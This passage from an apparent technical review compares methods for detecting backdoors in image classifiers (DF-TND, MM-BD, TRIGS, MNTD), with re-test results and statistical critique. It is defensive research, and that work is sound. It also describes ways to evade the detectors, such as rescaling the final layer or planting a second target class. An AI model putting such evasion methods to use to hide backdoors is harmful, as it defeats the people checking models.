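That range looks wide, but they found it by examining networks they trained themselves and knew to be clean or backdoored. A defender with one suspect model can't do this, and logits have no fixed scale that would let a threshold carry over from one network to another. Multiplying all the weights and biases of a network's final layer by the same positive number multiplies every L_k by that number without changing any predicted class. An attacker could divide the final layer by 100, turning a rise of 600 into a rise of 6, which is less than the clean network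 reached.

Comparing each class's rise with those of the other classes in the same model would avoid this problem, because the common factor cancels out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the target's rise as an "evident outlier", and their diagram of the method ends in outlier detection, but the rule they state uses a fixed threshold. Wang, Xiang and colleagues, whose margin-based detector came later, assume that the defender has no clean classifiers for the same task. They note that such classifiers would make detection easier, because the defender could use them to set a threshold.

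### Results of the original experiments

The main experiment tested DF-TND on 10 backdoored and 10 clean networks, using 1,000 seed images. The networks classified images from either CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet cut down to nine classes. For the backdoored networks, 10% of the training images carried the trigger. DF-TND had an AUROC of 0.99 on both datasets when it started from random noise. When it started from real, clean images, its AUROC was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on Restricted ImageNet. Real images gave almost no advantage, so a defender without data could detect the backdoors in these experiments almost as well as one with data.

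Twenty networks are a small sample, though. Ten backdoored and ten clean networks form only 100 pairs, so if each network counts once, an AUROC of 0.99 means about one pair was in the wrong order. Even if a detector classified all 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would reach down to 69%, and the interval for its false positive rate would reach up to 31%. Using 1,000 seeds makes each network's score more stable but doesn't add any networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested their other detector, which uses a few clean images per class, on 170 networks, including some for German traffic signs, but did not report DF-TND's results on that larger collection.

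In a further experiment, only 5 of the 55 models were backdoored. The AUROC was again 0.99 on average. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of the flagged models are really backdoored as the detector catches more of them, was 0.96. Both figures are good, but they depend on how the detector ranked just five backdoored models.

DF-TND did less well on weak backdoors. At an attack success rate of 30%, its AUROC was 0.70, while the detector that uses clean images still scored 0.82. Clean images therefore seem to matter more when the trigger produces the target label less reliably. A backdoor that works 30% of the time can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

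The method also had an AUROC of 0.92 on a set of 40 models, 20 of which had undergone a feature-collision attack, a different kind of clean-label attack from the one that Turner and colleagues studied. The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training images so that the network's internal representation of them resembles that of another class. In one example, an image looks like a deer to a person but resembles a plane to the network. The trained network then misclassifies images of the victim class without needing a trigger. The result shows that the hidden neurons can reveal other kinds of poisoning, but it gives little evidence about clean-label attacks that use a trigger.

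All the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. The triggers planted with wrong labels were static: a dot, a cross or a triangle near a corner of the image, or a watermark on the ImageNet photographs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test triggers that change with the input or that work only on images from certain classes.

### What the recovered images show

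The difference between an optimised image and its seed serves as a candidate trigger. In the paper's illustrations, this difference often has the recognisable shape of the real trigger for backdoored networks, whether the seed was a photograph or noise, but looks like random noise for clean networks.

The recovered shape often differs from the original in colour or position. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues moved the trigger in the training images, the recovered pattern moved too, but not always to the right position. When they enlarged the trigger from 3×3 to 9×9 pixels, the recovered pattern also covered a larger area. They suggest that the network's convolutions shift and enlarge the set of patterns that act as triggers. This is plausible for ResNet-50, the 50-layer network behind these illustrations, because each neuron in its penultimate layer averages a filter's response over all positions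 in the image. A pattern can therefore excite the neuron from almost anywhere, and additional copies may excite it further, so maximising the neuron's activation does little to favour the pattern's original position.

Increasing the sparsity penalty λ made the recovered patterns sparser, but the trigger's shape still appeared in the backdoored network's patterns and not in the clean network's. However, the penalty may hide a trigger that spreads its effect over many pixels, as in the toy example with 16 weak pixels.

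The verdict depends only on the logits, and these pictures are just illustrations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues judged them by eye, next to the real trigger, and didn't measure how often someone who had never seen the trigger would recognise it in the pictures. Later methods are designed to produce sharper reconstructions that people can inspect.

### Later tests

*FreeEagle* includes a much larger test of DF-TND, using its official code and default settings. The test covered four combinations of dataset and network, with 200 clean models for each and usually a similar number of backdoored models for each kind of attack. The triggers were patches, blended overlays and photo filters that change the whole image, each in an ordinary and a source-specific version. The researchers set the threshold using 30% of the models, whose status they knew, and allowed at most 5% false positives. They then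 tested the remaining models and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table shows the share of backdoored models that DF-TND caught, at false positive rates between 1% and 5%.

| Dataset and network | Patch | Blended | Filter | Patch, source-specific | Blended, source-specific | Filter, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (20 classes), ResNet-50 | 76% | 32% | 90% | 18% | 23% | 38% |
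| German traffic signs, GoogLeNet | 23% | 8% | 31% | 19% | 17% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Handwritten digits, small 7-layer network | 5% | 23% | 0% | 4% | 9% | 3% |

Across all the models, DF-TND caught 11% of the backdoored ones at a false positive rate of 5%, where random flagging would catch 5%. It caught none of the models with either of two more unusual triggers, a green meadow behind a sheep or a mixture of features from two classes.

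The CIFAR-10 row is the hardest to reconcile with the original results, since both experiments included ordinary patch triggers on that dataset. The patch triggers in the later test succeeded 99.9% of the time on average, so weak backdoors can't be the reason. *FreeEagle* suggests that DF-TND works better on deeper networks, which may yield better reconstructions of the input. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, while GoogLeNet has 22 and VGG-16 has 16. But the ResNet-50 models also worked on larger images and started from pretrained weights. The original illustrations for small CIFAR-10 images also came from ResNet-50, so the network is a more likely explanation than the image size.

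The two experiments probably also differed in how thoroughly they searched. The original used 1,000 seeds and 5,000 iterations, or 5 million image updates per network. In the later test, DF-TND took 58 seconds per ResNet-50 model on one graphics card, which is far too short for 5 million updates, so the default settings must use fewer seeds or iterations. A longer search might have done better, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported that their recovered patterns depended little on the choice of seed.

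According to *FreeEagle*, DF-TND does poorly on source-specific backdoors because it relies on finding a change that sends any image to the target class, which a source-specific trigger doesn't do. Its 90% detection rate for filters on ResNet-50 is more surprising, because a photo filter changes the whole image and a search that penalises every changed pixel should have trouble reproducing it. The search may have found a smaller pattern that excited the same neurons. If so, DF-TND can correctly flag a backdoored network without recovering a pattern that resembles the trigger.

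Two papers from 2026, with several authors in common, tested DF-TND on a wider range of attacks. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. Both set the thresholds using separate models already known to be backdoored or clean. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of backdoored models that DF-TND detected, and the second is its false positive rate.

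| Dataset | Yu, Fang and colleagues | Yu, Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 40% / 50% | 40% / 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% / 4.5% | 20% / 4.5% |
| German traffic signs | 20.8% / 9.0% | 7.1% / 9.0% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 26.8% / 2.3% | 0.7% / 2.3% |
| All | 22.4% / 10.5% | 7.3% / 9.1% |

The false positive rates are the same for every dataset, and the detection rates are the same for two of them, so neither paper independently confirms the other. Some figures in the second paper also don't match its stated numbers of models. For example, a false positive rate of 4.54% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3 of the 66 clean models in the first paper, but to no whole number of the 77 in the second. The gap between the two sets of detection rates may partly reflect stricter counting, because Yu, Yin and colleagues imply that a detection generally counts only if the detector also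 names the right target class.

It is also unclear how closely these tests followed the original method. To save time on the traffic signs and TinyImageNet, both papers ran DF-TND only for the suspected target class. Running it over all classes of TinyImageNet would have taken more than 11 hours per model. But the 2020 objective does not depend on a class, so its search does not have to be repeated for each one. The researchers therefore seem to have used a modified version. All three re-tests, including the one in *FreeEagle*, also come from papers that introduce a competing detector, so the researchers had little reason to look for the settings that suit DF-TND best.

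Most of the attacks in the 2026 collections are harder to detect than those in the original experiments. Six of the ten kinds used on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs are subtler than a fixed patch or overlay, and some of their triggers vary from image to image. Neither paper gives DF-TND's results for each attack, so its low overall scores don't show how well it detects simple patches. The handwritten digits are an exception, because every backdoored model in that group had a simple BadNets-type patch. In the test by Yu, Fang and colleagues, DF-TND caught 8 of those 20 models and wrongly flagged 11 of the 22 clean ones. Both kinds of network in that group were very small, and *FreeEagle* had already found that DF-TND does not generalise well to small models.

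## Comparing the largest margin each class can reach

DF-TND compares logits with a fixed threshold, which a defender with only one model can't set reliably. MM-BD, short for "maximum-margin-based backdoor detection", instead compares the classes within one model. Wang, Xiang and colleagues released it in 2022 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. For each class, the method searches for the image that gives the largest margin. If one class can reach a far larger margin than the rest, the method flags the model as backdoored and identifies that class as the target.

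### The search

For a classifier with K classes and logits g₁ to g_K, the statistic for class c is

r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ]

The only constraint is that every pixel value of x must lie between 0 and 1. The search is ordinary activation maximisation applied to the margin. After each step, it moves any pixel value outside this range to the nearest limit, and it stops when the margin changes by less than 0.001% between steps. Wang, Xiang and colleagues run it from 30 random images for each class and keep the largest margin.

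The search uses no mask and doesn't penalise large or rough patterns, so it doesn't favour any type of trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues say the overfitting that widens the target's margin doesn't depend on the type of trigger either. They expect it even for input-dependent triggers, because these still share features in the network's internal representation. In the toy example, even the trigger spread over 16 weak pixels raised the target's largest margin from 10 to 26.

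The search maximises the margin because maximising the logit alone, though simpler, causes false alarms when some classes resemble each other. In a clean classifier for TinyImageNet, the image that maximised the "plunger" logit had a similarly high "drumstick" logit, so its margin was small. If many classes have a similar class like this, a class without one looks like an outlier. When the search maximises the margin directly, most classes reach a fairly large margin.

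### From ten margins to a verdict

Let r_max be the largest of the K margins. The decision rule is:

1. Set r_max aside.
2. Fit a probability distribution H₀, the null distribution, to the other K − 1 margins. Wang, Xiang and colleagues use a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive values.
3. Compute p = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1), where H₀(r) is the probability that a value drawn from the distribution is at most r.
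4. If p is below 0.05, flag the model and name the class with r_max as the target.

The exponent accounts for the number of classes. H₀(r_max) is the chance that one ordinary class stays below r_max, and raising it to the power K − 1 gives the chance that K − 1 independent classes all stay below it. The p-value is the chance that at least one of them would reach r_max if the network had no backdoor.

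Suppose a ten-class model gives margins of 8, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 15, 16 and 24. The nine smaller margins have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. A Gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a shape parameter of 16 and a scale parameter of 0.75. It produces a value above 24 with probability 0.00066, so p = 1 − 0.99934⁹ ≈ 0.006, and the method flags the model.

If the largest margin were 20 instead, the probability for a single class would be about 0.01, which looks suspicious on its own. But with nine classes, p is about 0.09, and the model passes.

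Multiplying all the logits by the same number scales the margins and the fitted distribution equally, so p stays the same. An attacker therefore can't hide a backdoor from this test by shrinking the final layer's weights and biases, as they could with DF-TND's fixed threshold.

### What the comparison assumes

The method starts from random images, so it needs no clean ones, and it compares the classes of a single model with each other, so it needs no reference models. However, it needs a reasonable number of classes, most of which are not backdoor targets.

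A second target class can hide the first by widening the fitted distribution. If the class with a margin of 16 in the example also reached 24, p would rise to about 0.2. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so no ordinary classes are left to fit. Wang, Xiang and colleagues built ten such models for CIFAR-10 and found that their margins were still clearly larger than those of clean models, but a defender can detect this only with a threshold set from other models or prior knowledge of the task.

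Having few classes causes a different problem. For CIFAR-10, the null distribution is fitted to only nine margins. The rule also excludes the largest margin even when the model is clean and that margin belongs with the others. This makes the fitted distribution too narrow, so the largest margin looks more unusual than it is.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues state that a threshold of 0.05 should in theory produce 5% false positives. But if clean margins were independent and normally distributed, and the defender fitted a normal distribution in the same way, the rule would flag more than 20% of clean models with ten classes, about 10% with 43 classes and 8% with 100. Real margins need not be normal, but the calculation shows why 5% is too optimistic when there are few classes.

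The defender must also choose the form of the distribution and the threshold. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries in the Rayan AI Contest, describes a similar test on each class's highest confidence score. The test fits an exponential distribution to all scores but the largest and flags a model if p is below 0.08. The contestants tried every candidate distribution in a standard software library and chose the exponential because it best separated clean from backdoored models, a comparison that a defender with one suspect model can't make.

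### Results of the original experiments

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested five triggers, each planted with wrong labels:

- the faint chessboard overlay described earlier;
- a single pixel brightened by 75 parts in 255;
- a small patch of random noise;
- a small patch of one colour;
- a noise patch blended into the image at 20% strength.

The table shows the share of clean models wrongly flagged and the share of backdoored models detected. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the correct target class.

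| Dataset | Clean models flagged | Chessboard | Single pixel | Noise patch | One-colour patch | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trigger works on one class | 13% | 87% | 83% | 90% | 77% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger works on all classes | 13% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| German traffic signs (43 classes) | 10% | 73% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
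| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 0% | not tested | not tested | 90% | not tested | not tested |

Most figures come from 30 models, but those for TinyImageNet, the chessboard and blended patch on CIFAR-100, and the noise patch on traffic signs come from ten. The two CIFAR-10 rows use the same clean models.

MM-BD's detection rate varied much less between triggers than the rates of methods that assume a particular kind of trigger. In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse detected at least 93% of the CIFAR-10 models with a noise patch but no more than 37% of those with a blended patch, and it wrongly flagged 43% of the clean ones. MM-BD was weakest on the chessboard trigger, at least when there were more than ten classes. It also did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10 when the trigger worked on images from only one class.

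Across the CIFAR-10 models, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the false positive rate from 11.3% to 0, but it also cut the detection rate from 91.3% to 82.3%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues could measure these rates only because they knew which models were clean.

On one graphics card, the method took an average of 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, 37 seconds for traffic signs, 115 seconds for CIFAR-100 and about eight minutes for TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse took about five minutes for CIFAR-10 and three hours for TinyImageNet.

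### Subtler attacks and other kinds of data

A further experiment on CIFAR-10 tested MM-BD against attacks designed to evade human notice or earlier detectors. MM-BD detected 8 of 10 models with input-dependent triggers and all 10 with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. It also detected all three models with a label-smoothed attack, which spreads the backdoor over several individually weak triggers.

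For clean-label attacks, detection rose with the poisoning rate and the attack's success.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

The overfitting explanation predicts this, since a network that has barely learned the trigger shouldn't have an unusually large margin for the target class. The method missed few fully effective backdoors here, but it missed four of the ten that work 65% of the time, and those can still do harm.

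Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to the weight updates to limit what a network learns from any one example, reduced the margins of all classes. MM-BD still detected all five backdoored models trained this way, because it compares classes only with each other. However, these models classified only 58% of clean images correctly, so they are not typical of models that people would use.

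The method also works on data other than images. It correctly classified all 20 speech-command models, ten of which were backdoored. On three-dimensional point clouds, it correctly classified 8 of 10 clean models and 7 of 10 backdoored ones. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic backdoors in clean point-cloud models may explain the weaker result. Text is harder because words don't vary continuously like pixels, so a gradient search may not work. *CSO-LLM* (2026) examines whether margin-based detection suits language models.

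The experiments also show that a model without a backdoor can have a large margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained clean CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images of each class except trucks, which had more. The method tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. In another test, they trained a clean model with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded a large margin for one class. The model was 91.4% accurate, yet its p-value was about 10⁻¹¹. An honest developer would have no reason to train a model that way, but the result shows that the statistic measures how strongly a class can dominate the others, whatever the cause.

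They also found that an attacker who knows the defence and controls the whole training process can evade it, but doing so lowers accuracy or attack success and makes training take longer.

### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested MM-BD on weaker poisoning. For each attack, they used roughly the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a success rate of about 90%, trained ten models, and ran the detector five times on each. Miller and Kesidis also worked on the original method. The table shows the results for triggers that work on all classes.

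| | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | TinyImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models flagged | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| Noise patch | 82% | 52% | 96% |
| Chessboard | 100% | 10% | 28% |
| Single pixel (four on TinyImageNet) | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Blended patch | 98% | 78% | 100% |
| WaNet | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| Input-dependent | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Clean-label | 30% | 100% | not tested |
| Reduced colours | 0% | 100% | 62% |

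Results were much worse on CIFAR-10 when the trigger worked on images from only one class. The detection rate was 66% for the noise patch, 32% for the chessboard, 10% for input-dependent triggers and 0% for WaNet. It fell to 40% for the noise patch and 0% for the chessboard when the attacker also trained the model to ignore the trigger on other classes.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates mainly to the low poisoning rates. When they raised the poisoning rate to 10% for four of the attacks that work on all CIFAR-10 classes, detection rose from 30% to 78% for the clean-label attack, from 0% to 66% for reduced colours, from 76% to 88% for input-dependent triggers and from 90% to 98% for WaNet.

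But the poisoning rate does not explain every difference. For the blended patch working on one CIFAR-10 class, both experiments used ResNet-18 and poisoned 2% of the training set, yet detection was 87% in the original and 52% in the re-test. For the single pixel, detection fell from 83% to 68% even though the re-test poisoned 3% of the training set instead of 2%. The blended-patch attacks were somewhat less successful in the re-test, and with ten models per attack, some of the differences could be due to chance.

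Yang and colleagues also note that natural features can give an ordinary class a large margin. Such classes cause false alarms in clean models and may hide the target class in backdoored ones. To counter this, they penalise the search when the image's internal features resemble those of real images of the class. An ordinary class then loses most of what made its margin large, while the target class keeps the trigger's contribution.

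With this change, the method wrongly flagged 4% of clean CIFAR-10 models, down from 14%, and caught 96% of the models with a noise patch for one class, up from 66%. However, this version needs about ten clean images per class, so a defender who has only the weights can't use it.

Other re-tests suggest that the network's architecture matters as much as the attack. *ArcGen* (2025), which introduces a competing detector trained on shadow models, tested MM-BD against BadNets attacks on several architectures. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.96 on ResNet18 and SENet18 for both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It was only 0.58 on MobileNetV2 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.44 and 0.50 on EfficientNetB0 for both datasets. Results on vision transformers were also close to chance. Because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, a better cutoff would not make the method reliable on those networks.

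The two overlapping benchmarks from 2026 that included DF-TND produced even lower figures. Yu, Fang and colleagues report that it detected 38.7% of backdoored models across four datasets, with a false positive rate of 21.4%, while Yu, Yin and colleagues report 35.1% and 19.4%. On CIFAR-10, the method caught about a third of the backdoored models and flagged more than a quarter of the clean ones. Both groups tuned its threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture and generally poisoned 10% of the training images, so neither an unsuitable threshold nor weak poisoning is likely to explain the poor results.

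The mixture of attacks is only part of the reason, because MM-BD also did poorly on simple patches. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained models with eight patches that differed in size, colour and position. The table shows the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88% / 15% | 43% / 20% |
| VGG16 | 19% / 40% | 85% / 15% |
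| GoogLeNet | 6% / 50% | 18% / 10% |
| ResNet18 | 25% / 10% | 78% / 5% |
| PreActResNet18 | 47% / 20% | 95% / 35% |

Detection depended heavily on what the patch looked like. On CIFAR-10, the method detected every model backdoored with one patch on all architectures except GoogLeNet, but only 4 of 20 models backdoored with another.

These figures also conflict with the other tests. On ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, the detection rate for patch triggers was 25% here but at least 77% in the original experiments, and *ArcGen* reported an AUROC of 0.94. EfficientNet had one of the worst results in *ArcGen* but the best one here on CIFAR-10, although the versions of the network differed. Training may partly explain the conflict, because the training procedure can affect how large the margins become. The original experiments used the Adam optimiser, whereas both 2026 benchmarks used stochastic gradient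 descent. Nobody has isolated this effect, so a good result on one architecture is weak evidence about another, or even about the same one trained differently.

Attacks that plant a backdoor without ordinary training test the overfitting explanation more directly. Yu, Fang and colleagues tested MM-BD on DFBA, which edits a model's weights directly, and it caught only two of more than 60 models. When the attacker instead flipped individual bits of the stored weights, MM-BD caught 17 of 40. The failure on DFBA is expected if the large margin comes from training on many copies of the same trigger.

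The speed advantage also shrinks for large models. In the 2026 benchmarks, a TinyImageNet model took about 30 minutes on average, and a vision transformer took at least an hour and a half.

### A suspicious class but no trigger

When MM-BD flags a model, the defender learns which class is suspicious but not what sets off the backdoor. The search produces an image for that class, but the image can contain anything that increases the margin, including the natural features of the class. The search has no penalty to remove what the trigger doesn't need.

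The search also does not require the pattern to work on other images, so the large margin shows only that this complete image gets an extreme response. Unlike a candidate trigger from Neural Cleanse, the image has no mask, so there is no obvious part to cut out and test on photographs.

Without a reconstructed trigger, the defender also cannot use a common repair, which is to add the trigger to clean images and retrain the model to classify them correctly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues instead apply the activation caps described earlier. When set with 20 clean images per class, the caps reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 2% and 12% for the four triggers confined to a small area. The rate for the chessboard backdoor stayed above 99%, although MM-BD had detected most of the models with that backdoor.

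## Classifying models by the images they produce

MM-BD searches for an extreme image for each class but uses only the size of its margin. The image may also contain visible signs of a backdoor, such as a bright patch in one corner. TRIGS (Hussein and colleagues, preprint 2023, International Conference on Pattern Recognition 2024) keeps the images and trains a second neural network, the detector, to tell from them whether a model has a backdoor. The detector learns from shadow models, so TRIGS compares a suspect model with other models rather than comparing the classes within the suspect.

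### How TRIGS builds a signature

For a classifier with K classes, TRIGS runs 2K searches. Each starts from a random image and either maximises or minimises the logit of one class. To minimise the logit f_c of class c, the search looks for the image x that minimises

f_c(x) + λ₁ · ‖x‖₂ + λ₂ · TV(x)

where ‖x‖₂ is the L2 penalty, TV(x) is the total variation penalty, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. To maximise the logit, the search uses −f_c(x) instead and keeps the penalties. Each search takes 200 steps. The 2K resulting images together form the model's signature.

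A ten-class model produces 20 images and a 1,000-class model produces 2,000, so training the detector on models with many classes takes a lot of computation. Hussein and colleagues therefore also tried a compressed signature. At each pixel position, they collect the values of every colour channel in every image and calculate 11 statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, three quartiles and the counts in four histogram bins. They do this for the minimised images, the maximised images and both sets combined, which gives 33 numbers per position regardless of the number of classes. The statistics no longer show which class an image belonged to, but they preserve location, so a patch in the corner of an image still appears in the corner of the signature.

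The detector is a ResNeXt-50, a standard image classifier, with its first layer changed to accept a signature instead of a three-colour picture.

### Why minimising a logit can reveal the trigger

Most earlier work on activation maximisation ignored the opposite search, for images that minimise a class's logit. Hussein and colleagues argue that this search should help detect backdoors because adding the trigger is an easy way to suppress any class except the target. When a network trains on a poisoned image with the usual cross-entropy loss, each update raises the target's logit and lowers the others, especially those of classes to which the network still assigns high probability. If the poisoned images come from many classes, the trigger should end up lowering many logits.

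The toy classifier from earlier has ten classes with ten pixels each, and four corner pixels that strongly raise the target's logit. Suppose that poisoning has also given each corner pixel a weight of −1 in the other nine logits. Starting from a black image, a search that minimises any of those nine logits lights the four corner pixels and lowers the logit from 0 to −4. Nine of the ten minimised images therefore show only the trigger, and the target's image stays black.

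The maximised images are less revealing than the minimised ones. Each class's maximised image lights ten pixels of its own, and only the target's also lights the corners. Corner pixels and class pixels are therefore each lit in one image out of ten, so both have a mean brightness of 0.1. The median brightness across the maximised images is 0 everywhere, whereas across the minimised images it is 1 at the corners and 0 elsewhere.

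The argument fails if the trigger raises the target's logit without lowering the others. If the corner weights in the other logits kept their original value of 0, the minimised images would stay black. Hussein and colleagues did not measure how far real triggers lower each logit. They show the signatures of one clean and one backdoored CIFAR-10 model. The trigger was in a corner of the training images, and the backdoored model's minimised images have clear marks at the corners.

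### Results on three collections of models

Hussein and colleagues tested TRIGS on three collections, each with 100 clean and 100 backdoored test models. Two of the collections came from *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) and contain CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers, with small patches as triggers. Kolouri and colleagues made 20 patches and used ten only in the training models and the other ten only in the test models, so the detector was trained without any of the test triggers. Hussein and colleagues trained TRIGS on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 models and 2,000 labelled TinyImageNet models, half of them backdoored.

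For the third collection, Hussein and colleagues trained 1,200 vision transformers to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of square tiles instead of using convolutions. All the models started from the same public weights and trained for one more pass through the data. In the backdoored half, 1% of the training images carried a 32×32 patch at a random position, with a different patch for each model. Accuracy on clean images was 78–79% in both halves, but adding the trigger reduced the backdoored models' accuracy on the other classes to almost zero. They trained the detector on 1,000 of these models.

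Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the accuracy. Universal Litmus Patterns is Kolouri and colleagues' detector, and k-Arm is a trigger-inversion method that classifies a model by the size of the trigger it finds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet, vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.64 / 61% | 0.74 / 71% | not tested |
| k-Arm | 0.68 / 51% | 0.65 / 54% | 0.51 / 50% |
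| MM-BD | 0.90 / 79% | 1.00 / 97% | 0.59 / 51% |
| TRIGS, maximised images | 0.60 / 57% | 0.93 / 83% | 0.73 / 66% |
| TRIGS, minimised images | 0.96 / 92% | 0.96 / 92% | 0.82 / 75% |
| TRIGS, both | 0.95 / 90% | 0.98 / 93% | 0.94 / 87% |
| TRIGS, pixel statistics | 0.99 / 96% | 1.00 / 99% | 0.84 / 76% |

Minimised images worked better than maximised ones for classifying models in all three collections, most clearly on CIFAR-10. This supports the argument about suppression, though not in every detail. Each backdoor in the two public collections redirects images from one source class to one target, so the argument predicts a strong effect mainly on the source class's logit. Either the trigger also lowered other logits, or the detector needed a trace in only a few images.

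No version of TRIGS was best in every test. Pixel statistics gave the highest AUROC on the public collections, but on the vision transformers they scored 0.84 and the full set of images scored 0.94. A defender could choose between them by testing both on labelled models held back from training. The full set takes a lot of computation, at 400,000 image updates per ImageNet model. Hussein and colleagues trained only three detectors for each version that used whole images.

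The comparison with MM-BD is uneven because TRIGS learned from at least 1,000 labelled models of the same kind as the test models, while MM-BD used none. Even so, MM-BD matched TRIGS on TinyImageNet. It did poorly on vision transformers, as it did in the *ArcGen* tests. Hussein and colleagues suspect that the target class of a backdoored transformer may not develop an unusually large margin. Another possible reason is that the transformers in both tests were fine-tuned briefly from pre-trained weights, which may not produce the overfitting that MM-BD relies on.

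The low figures for Universal Litmus Patterns are harder to explain. Kolouri and colleagues reported AUROCs of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on TinyImageNet, but Hussein and colleagues could not get close to these scores with the published code. The *ArcGen* tests used different CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers and also produced much lower AUROCs, between 0.55 and 0.78 on the architectures used for training.

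Each collection has enough test models for reasonably precise estimates. With 100 clean and 100 backdoored models, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.02. A bigger limitation is that every trigger was a patch. On CIFAR-10, the patches were always in a corner in both training and test models, so the detector could have learned to rely on the corners. That can't fully explain its performance, since TRIGS also did well on TinyImageNet, where the patches were at random positions. But Hussein and colleagues did not test blended overlays, warped images or input-dependent triggers, on which MM-BD has at least some results.

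### Shadow models that differ from the suspect

In practice, a defender's shadow models will not match the suspect model so closely. To study this, Hussein and colleagues trained new TinyImageNet models. The simulated attacker used half of the training images, and the defender used a separate 4% to 10%. For each amount of data, the defender trained 1,000 shadow models with a small ResNet architecture. The test models used either the same architecture or VGG16, and every backdoored model had its own random patch. TRIGS used pixel statistics in all of these tests.

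When the architectures matched, 6% of the data was enough for excellent results. On VGG16, the AUROC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9. Reducing the number of shadow models from 1,000 to 250 did little harm, especially if the defender had at least 8% of the data, but results were worse with only 100 models.

Other detectors that learn from shadow models also lose accuracy on new architectures. The closest forerunner of TRIGS is *One-Pixel Signature* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020). The method starts with a black image, tries every brightness level at one pixel at a time, and records the highest probability that each class reaches. It needs access only to the model's outputs, but it takes about 200,000 evaluations for a small greyscale digit, whereas TRIGS takes 4,000 gradient steps for a ten-class model. Trained on 300 clean and 300 backdoored digit classifiers, the detector was 96% accurate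 on models with the same architecture. When it was trained on two architectures and tested on a third, its accuracy was between 77% and 85%.

The best-known detector of this kind is MNTD ("Meta Neural Trojan Detection"), from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. It does not create new images for each suspect. Instead, it gives every model the same inputs, called queries, and classifies the outputs:

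1. The defender trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models. The backdoored ones have triggers of random shape, position, pattern and transparency.
2. Gradient descent adjusts ten queries and a small classifier together until the shadow models' outputs on these queries separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.
3. The defender runs the ten queries through the suspect and passes its outputs to the classifier.

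MNTD averaged an AUROC of 0.97 across tasks with images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. It also scored at least 0.98 on all-to-all attacks, in which every class is a target, although its shadow models had only single-target backdoors.

Labelled models also give the defender a way to set a threshold, which DF-TND lacked. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), MNTD uses the median score of its shadow models as its threshold. Such a threshold is reliable only if the suspect model's scores are comparable to those of the shadow models.

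That link can fail when the architecture is new. Xu, Wang and colleagues trained MNTD on five architectures for telling cats from dogs and tested it on a sixth. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on which architecture they left out. *ArcGen* reports a much larger drop for traffic-sign models with patch triggers, where MNTD scored 0.87 to 0.97 on the three architectures it had trained on but only 0.52 to 0.57 on three others.

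The *ArcGen* detector is designed to remove the architecture's influence. It adds layers that process the suspect model's outputs, and trains them so that another network cannot identify which architecture produced those outputs. This raised the scores on the three new architectures to 0.94, 0.84 and 0.62. However, the defender in these experiments had 45% of the original training set, far more than a repository operator is likely to have.

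### Who trains the shadow models?

Whether TRIGS counts as data-free depends on who trains the shadow models. If the defender trains them, the defender needs clean images. TRIGS gave excellent results with 6% of TinyImageNet, which is 6,000 images, or 30 per class. A defender with that many clean images could also run Neural Cleanse, or Yang and colleagues' version of MM-BD, which needs about ten images per class.

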